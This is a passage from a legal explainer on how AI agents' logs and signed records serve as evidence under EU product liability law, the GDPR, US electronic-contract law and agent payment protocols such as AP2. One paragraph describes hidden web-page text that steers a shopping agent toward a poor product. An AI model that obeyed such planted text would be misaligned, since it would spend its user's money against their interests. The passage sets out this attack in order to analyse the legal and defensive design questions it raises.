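| The maker has the log but won't hand it over | The court presumes a defect |
| It deleted the log on a 30-day schedule before she complained | Probably no presumption for failure to disclose, because the log was no longer at its disposal |
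| It deleted the log after she complained | Unclear; a court might treat this as a failure to disclose or apply national rules on destroyed evidence |
| The agent never recorded its actions, and no law required it to | No presumption for failure to disclose |
| The law required a logging function that the agent lacked | The court presumes a defect, if the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of damage |

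The last row connects the two EU laws. According to the recitals, a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement if it lacks the means of logging its operation that EU or national law requires. From August 2028, this could affect an AI system in a medical device. It doesn't help with the photographs, because an agent that tidies files isn't high-risk. It also covers only a missing logging function, so the claimant would need another argument if the maker built the recorder but later lost a log.

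The second row shows the weak point of the Directive. Article 9 does not require a maker to keep anything, so a maker that lawfully deletes its logs early may be better off than one that keeps them and has to disclose them. A court could read "disposal" more broadly to avoid this result, but the ordinary meaning of the word favours the maker.

The maker's advantage is smaller than it looks, though. The florist can argue that deleting originals when asked to remove duplicates is an obvious malfunction. She can also argue that proving the defect without the log is excessively difficult and that the recovery report makes a defect likely. If the court accepts either argument, the maker has to rebut the presumption, and the log would have been its best evidence. It might have shown that she ticked "include originals" on a screen listing all 6,000 files. In that case the agent may not have been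 defective, or the court could reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault.

When a log still exists, Article 10 is harsher on a manufacturer than the US federal rule on lost data, because the court can presume a defect without finding any intent to hide evidence. But the presumption covers only the defect, so the florist still has to prove her €1,800 loss.

### Why most claims against professionals stay under national law

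The photographs qualify because they are private. The Directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for work. According to the recitals, it also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately. If the agent had wiped the florist's shop ledger, she would have no claim under the Directive, even though she is an individual and the same fault caused the loss.

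Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury, damaged property or lost data, doesn't count either. Examples are the extra tax on her brother's $30,000 loan and the $2 million refund that a buyer's lawyers failed to spot. In the refund case, the claimant is also a company.

The accountant's advice is a service, and the Directive doesn't cover services as such. It also doesn't change national claims for breach of contract or negligence, so national law would govern nearly all disputes between clients and professionals. Rules on evidence differ between countries, and Articles 9 and 10 don't apply to these claims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

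A directive also needs national legislation before a claimant can rely on it against a private company. The deadline for that legislation is 9 December 2026, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* described the member states as "racing to transpose" the Directive by then. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't invent a presumption that contradicts a national statute. A lawyer with a case like the florist's therefore has to check the local statute before citing Article 10.

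### Storage limits under the GDPR

The periods in these laws give companies a reason to keep logs for a long time. Under the Directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A manufacturer that wants to be able to defend itself might therefore keep every log for ten years.

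The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast limits the personal data that logs may contain and how long it may be kept. An organisation must collect no more personal data than it needs, protect it, and keep it in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. Neither the AI Act nor the Directive overrides these rules, and the AI Act expressly sets aside its six-month minimum where data protection law provides otherwise.

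In most cases a firm can satisfy both sides if it decides in advance what each record is for, who may open it and when to delete it. For the agent that ranks job applicants, the accountant's schedule might look like this:

| Record | Purpose | Access | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log with applicant numbers instead of names | Monitoring under the AI Act | The person overseeing the agent | 12 months after the run |
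| Applications, rankings and the reviewer's decision | Filling the job | Recruiters | Moved to a closed archive when the job is filled |
| The closed archive | Answering a discrimination claim | One partner and the firm's lawyer | Five years after the decision |
| Records of a disputed application | Defending that claim | The lawyer | When the dispute ends |

Replacing names with numbers lowers the risk of a leak, but the log remains personal data as long as somebody can match the numbers to people. A privacy regulator would question the five-year archive most. The accountant has a reasonable case for it, because French law gives applicants that long to sue, but he would find it hard to justify archiving material unrelated to why he chose one person over another. If an applicant asks him to erase her data, he can keep the part he needs to defend a legal claim.

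The July amendment uses a stricter version of the same method. It lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in an AI system. They must document who has access, keep other parties from accessing the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

That deletion rule can also destroy evidence. Suppose the accountant tests the agent in March, finds that it marks down applicants from one ethnic group, corrects it in April and deletes the test data. In October, an applicant whom the agent ranked in February sues. The deleted data could have helped her show how the agent treated people like her. The accountant can keep overall statistics, such as that the agent shortlisted 12% of one group and 30% of another, because they needn't identify anyone, but her expert can no longer check them against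 the data. If she had threatened to sue in March, the accountant could have argued for keeping the data as evidence, although the amendment has no express exception for this.

The ten-year period for product claims is just as hard to reconcile with the GDPR. If a software maker has 200,000 users and one in 20,000 eventually sues, it will need the logs of 10 people. Keeping full logs of everyone's files for a decade would put the other 199,990 users' privacy at risk without benefiting them, and the possibility of a lawsuit is a weak justification. The maker could instead keep test results and fault statistics for each version, which contain no user files. It could also give each user a copy of the agent's log to keep. Unless the agent had deleted that copy too, the florist would then have had her own record of what happened at 2:14 a.m.

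## Contracts made or performed by agents: proof of authority and terms on logs

A contract can require someone to keep an agent's log where no law does. The accountant could insist on such a term when he buys the tax agent, and the florist could ask for one in her engagement letter. Agents also make contracts themselves, for example by ordering stock, and the person the agent acts for may then dispute that a contract exists.

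### When an agent places an order

Suppose the florist lets an agent reorder roses from a wholesaler whose software accepts orders automatically. The agent orders 5,000 stems, and nobody at either business looks at the order until the truck arrives.

In most US states, the florist has probably bought the 5,000 roses. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. UETA defines an "electronic agent" to include any program that acts without an individual's review, so the term covers both the wholesaler's simple ordering system and the florist's AI agent. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided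 the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure works. The wholesaler could cite the florist's login, her delivery address and forty earlier orders from the same agent. Under the official comments, a program is a tool whose user is responsible for the results. A trace showing that the agent misread her stock count may help her claim against the agent's supplier, but it probably won't release her from the order.

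Maine's version of Section 10 lets an individual undo the effect of her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must also report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. That would help the florist if she had typed 5,000 instead of 500 on the wholesaler's website. It probably doesn't help when her own agent gets the number wrong, so she would have to rely on the general law of mistake. She might then escape the contract if the wholesaler had reason to know that the order was a mistake.

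Another rule in section 10 applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the two businesses had agreed that any order above 1,000 stems needed a confirmation code, and the wholesaler's software shipped the roses without asking for one. The buyer could cancel if she had followed the procedure and the check would have caught the error. The key evidence would then be a record of whether the wholesaler's system requested the code.

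### Orders that nobody expected

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, deals more directly with surprising orders. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted the text in July 2024, but a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three factors point to the florist, though she keeps any claim she has against the agent's supplier.

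Article 8, which countries can leave out, would let her disown the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

If she has ordered 400 to 600 stems a week for two years, the wholesaler's sales history is good evidence on the second condition. That evidence would be much weaker in the week before Valentine's Day. The first condition depends more on her own records. If the supplier had warned her that the agent sometimes added a zero, or she had raised its order limit to 10,000 stems, she could reasonably have expected a large order. A record of who changed the limit and when could matter more than the trace of the order.

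The drafters considered adding factors for judging a person's intention behind an automated action, but left the matter to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault at an exchange led trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. Because the software did only what its programmer had written, the court asked what he knew, mainly when he wrote it. This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that produced the florist's order. The instructions and limits she gave the agent are probably the nearest substitute.

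Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on a procedure in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this kind of trade. The European Law Institute had not approved the drafts as of May.

### Moffatt's screenshot

Consumers can rarely negotiate such a procedure, but they can still keep a record. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and applied for the reduced fare the day before his flight home. The airline refused because it didn't allow retroactive applications.

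In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a case before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, the main record of the chatbot's answer was Moffatt's own screenshot. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision doesn't mention a chat log from the airline. An employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", so nobody had much reason to question the screenshot.

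The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Because the award wasn't based on contract, the case doesn't decide when a chatbot can make one.

Air Canada also lost two points because it didn't produce documents. It relied on contract terms but didn't supply a copy. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way, which came from a phone call.

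This tribunal can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and a screenshot is easy to forge. If Air Canada had produced a reliable log showing a different answer, Moffatt might have needed the original image file or a browser history. But without the screenshot, the tribunal would have had only Moffatt's memory and whatever the airline chose to produce.

### A $120 limit and a $140 pair of shoes

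Moffatt's screenshot recorded what a company's software told a customer. When a customer's agent buys something, the shop also needs proof of what the customer allowed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through digital signatures. Google published AP2 in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords.

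AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which is built on "mandates". A mandate is a grant in a form that a shop or a payment company can check. Suppose the florist asks a shopping agent to find black non-slip work shoes for up to $120, then goes to bed. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two *open* mandates, which aren't yet tied to a particular purchase. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops. The Payment Mandate sets a maximum of $120.
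2. A screen with no language model behind it shows her these limits. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
3. Overnight, the agent fills a basket. The shop signs the checkout, which lists one pair of shoes at $140.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign two *closed* mandates for that exact basket.
5. The company that holds her payment details, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the open one. Because $140 is over the limit, it must refuse and return an error receipt.

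The purchase should therefore fail at step 5. The shop might not have noticed the problem, because AP2 keeps the price limit in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, which covers the items and the choice of shop. This split protects her privacy, since a shop that knew her limit might raise its price to match.

If the wallet skips the check and the payment succeeds, four parties have signed something:

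| Signer | Signed record | What it helps prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The florist, through the approval screen | The open mandates | The limit was $120 | Whether she read and understood the screen |
| The agent | The closed mandates | The agent accepted the $140 basket | Why it chose that pair |
| The shop | The checkout and its receipt | The item, the price and the order number | Whether the right shoes arrived |
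| The shop's payment processor | The payment receipt | The payment went through | Who must bear the extra $20 |

Anyone who holds both Payment Mandates can see that the charge exceeded the limit and that a payment company failed to stop it. AP2 leaves payment networks and the law to decide who bears the loss. The shop can argue that the order is attributable to the florist under UETA and that the shop never saw the limit. US law generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but the rule was written for use by another *person* without authority, and it isn't clear how it applies to an agent that overspends.

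The agent may also make its mistake earlier, by writing $150 in the open mandate. If the florist approves it without looking closely, every later check will succeed and the signed records will support the shop. The $120 figure will appear only in the chat, and AP2's mandates have no standard field for the original request. She would need the trace from the shopping agent's provider to show what she asked for.

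### What a valid signature leaves open

A vague instruction causes a similar problem. If a buyer asks for "decent shoes for work", the agent has to turn that into a list of specific products before she signs. Her signature is good evidence that she accepted the list, but not that the list was a sensible reading of her request. AP2 lets a shop ask the buyer to come back and confirm if it isn't sure it can meet her conditions.

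A dishonest web page can also mislead the agent, for example with hidden text saying that a poor pair of shoes at $118 is the best choice. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the limits to contain the loss. Here the agent stays within the limits and all the signatures are valid, but the florist has paid $118 for bad shoes. The mandates contain no sign of the hidden text, though a trace that saved the page might.

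A thief who can unlock a user's phone can approve a mandate that looks just like one of the user's own. The signature proves only that somebody used the key, so the user would have to rely on other evidence, such as the phone's location or a report of the theft, to show that the thief approved it. AP2 lets the approval screen add fraud-risk signals to the mandate but doesn't require them.

In one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate with its own key, rather than the user signing with a credential they hold. The mandate then shows only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. That may satisfy a merchant, but it is weak evidence if the user sues the provider for inventing that consent.

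According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the mandates and receipts together give "a non-repudiable picture of the transaction". That is fair as a description of the terms each party signed, but it overstates how well the records prove what the buyer intended. The specification leaves retention, retrieval and dispute handling to others. The shop or the shopping agent may hold one half of the evidence and the payment companies the other. Every holder has to store the mandates in their exact original form, or nobody can recompute the hashes that link them.

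Evidence of delivery has to come from elsewhere too. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes joining AP2 to a second protocol that would record delivery and hand over disputes. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, sees a related role for Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which would standardise how the parties present and check evidence of consent.

### A payment token without the buyer's signature

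The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, is simpler. Its *Delegate payment* requires a request for a payment token to include a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time, and the token works for only one purchase. Stripe demonstrated a similar token at a conference, in which a $50 charge was refused because the limit was $25, according to AI Engineer (2026).

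Such a token would stop a $140 charge if its maximum were $120. But it is tied to a checkout session, so the software may set the maximum after the basket exists. If the agent picks the $140 pair and the software then requests a $140 token, the charge will go through. The token has no field containing the buyer's signature. An optional signature on the request can help show which software sent it, but not what the florist agreed to.

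Both schemes can limit a loss. AP2 leaves better evidence when a buyer gives permission in advance, while the token requires less of the shop. A buyer would probably return a pair of unwanted shoes, so neither record would matter much. If an agent orders $140,000 of stock for a business, the business owner has good reason to prefer AP2's signed mandate.

### Terms that decide whether a log will exist

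When an agent does professional work, the contract that matters most for evidence is often the one between the professional and the supplier of the agent. The accountant's contract may be a set of standard terms that he accepted with a click. This table compares gaps that he could easily miss with terms that would have helped him in the florist's case:

| Subject | A gap | A more useful term |
|---|---|---|
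| Who logs | The supplier "may" log activity | The supplier logs every run, and the accountant logs his approvals |
| Fields | "Usage data" | Files received, with hashes; tool calls with their arguments, including rejected ones; results; software version |
| Ownership and inspection | The customer owns inputs and outputs | He can export the whole trace and show it to a client, an insurer or a court |
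| Retention | The supplier's current policy | A fixed period, and no deletion after he gives notice of a dispute |
| Incidents | Notice of data breaches | Notice of faults that may have caused wrong actions, with the dates and versions affected |
| Missing logs | Nothing | The supplier must disprove his account of what the agent received |

The ownership term may give customers less than it seems to. OpenAI's 2025 business terms, for example, gave customers ownership of their inputs and outputs. A tool call is arguably an output because the model writes it, but the harness's record that the call timed out is not clearly an input or an output. Owning a record is also of little use if the customer can't download it.

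Incident terms have a similar gap. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay, so many suppliers' contracts promise this. But if an update makes the tax agent count loans as sales, no data has been stolen or leaked, and the supplier could fix the fault in April without telling the accountant that the March returns may be wrong.

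The term in the last row would be the hardest to negotiate. Suppose the accountant can show that he uploaded the loan agreement, and the supplier has lost a log that it promised to keep. Under this term, the supplier would have to prove that the agent received the agreement, or the court would assume that it didn't. Courts often enforce terms between businesses about who must prove what, but they may refuse to enforce unfair ones. The term wouldn't bind the florist, who didn't sign the contract. It also shouldn't apply if the accountant caused the loss of the log, for example by turning logging off.

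A liability cap can make the presumption almost worthless. If the supplier limits its liability to twelve months of fees and the accountant pays $100 a month, he can recover at most $1,200, however clear the evidence is. If the florist loses $10,000, the accountant or his insurer pays the other $8,800. A firm with limited bargaining power might do better to ask for an export function than for a presumption.

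The engagement letter is the accountant's contract with the florist. Under the ethics code of the American Institute of CPAs, members should inform a client, preferably in writing, before they disclose confidential information to an outside service provider. A letter that gives this notice may name the type of tool without any promise about logs. The florist could ask the firm to keep a record of which files the agent received and who reviewed the return, and to give her copies on request. The accountant should promise only what his supplier lets him deliver, because if he promises records for seven years and the supplier deletes them after 30 days, the florist has a second claim against him.

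### The US government's draft clause

A very large customer can write its own terms. The US General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which federal agencies buy commercial products. In March 2026, it published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that the clause covered data use, changes to AI systems and performance standards, among other subjects. The clause would also have taken precedence over a seller's commercial terms on AI.

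That order of precedence is worth copying in any contract that requires logs. Without it, a customer might negotiate a two-year retention period and later find that the supplier's online terms allow deletion after 30 days. The contract should specify which document takes precedence if the two conflict, and whether the supplier can change its online terms without the customer's agreement.

In *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) called the contractors' obligations "substantial and wide-ranging". Suppliers and their lawyers opposed the draft, and so did a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. Its comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), found "several serious deficiencies" and argued that the draft would undermine its own objectives.

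On June 17, the GSA proposed a revised version of its clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the clause as being about data within large language models, which is narrower than the "artificial intelligence systems" in the first title. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning. The government would also have to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described the clause as a proposal on July 20.

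The exemption for trade secrets is reasonable, but a private contract that copied it should define it narrowly. Otherwise, a supplier might argue that the agent's hidden instructions are trade secrets. If those instructions told the tax agent to count every unexplained deposit as income, they would be the florist's most useful evidence.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers have good reasons to resist open access to their logs. A full log can contain the product's design, its rules for detecting misuse and, on a shared system, other customers' data. If any of 10,000 customers could send an inspector, the supplier would need staff to supervise the visits, and each visit would be a security risk.

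Many suppliers instead offer an outside auditor's annual report on their security controls. The report can show that a supplier generally protects its logs, but not what the agent received on March 14.

A contract can meet most of these objections by limiting inspection to the runs in dispute. The customer gets the trace of its own work, and an independent expert reads any confidential instructions and reports only whether they explain the error. The customer can pay for storage beyond the standard period. It can also pay for the expert, unless the expert finds a fault in the product. This arrangement would be too expensive for a $500 claim, but much cheaper than fighting over access in court.

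### Insurance that excludes AI

Professional liability insurance covers claims that a professional's work was negligent. If the policy doesn't mention AI, an accountant has a good argument that it covers poor supervision of an AI agent just as it would cover poor supervision of a junior.

Some insurers have started to remove that cover. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. It applies to claims based on or arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, and to claims about inadequate AI policies or training. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These are for general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and property damage, so they matter less to an accountant.

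Under an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, the accountant could lose his cover because of a good audit trail. The trace would prove that an agent prepared the return, which may be all the insurer needs. He could reply that the florist caused the error by typing "sales" next to the loan, and that it would have happened without an agent. But courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so he might lose that argument. Before he gives an agent any client work, he should check his policy for an exclusion and ask the insurer to remove it or limit it to unsupervised use.

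Some insurers now ask on their application forms whether a firm uses AI, for what work, and whether people review the results. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, includes logging of a system's activity in its standard, AIUC-1. Such logs can help an insurer find out whether a claim falls within the policy and whether it can recover money from somebody else.

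A wrong answer on the form can be worse than an honest admission. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multifactor authentication, an extra login check. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If the accountant states that a person reviews every return, but his approval log shows nine seconds for an 18-page return, his insurer might make the same argument. He would be safer describing what the firm does, such as reviewing every return over a certain amount and a sample of the rest.

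Once the florist complains, the policy will probably require him to tell the insurer promptly, cooperate with its investigation and not admit liability without its consent. An agent with access to his email could admit liability without that consent before he has read her letter, by replying that the firm had misclassified the loan and would pay. He can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any reply to a complaint.
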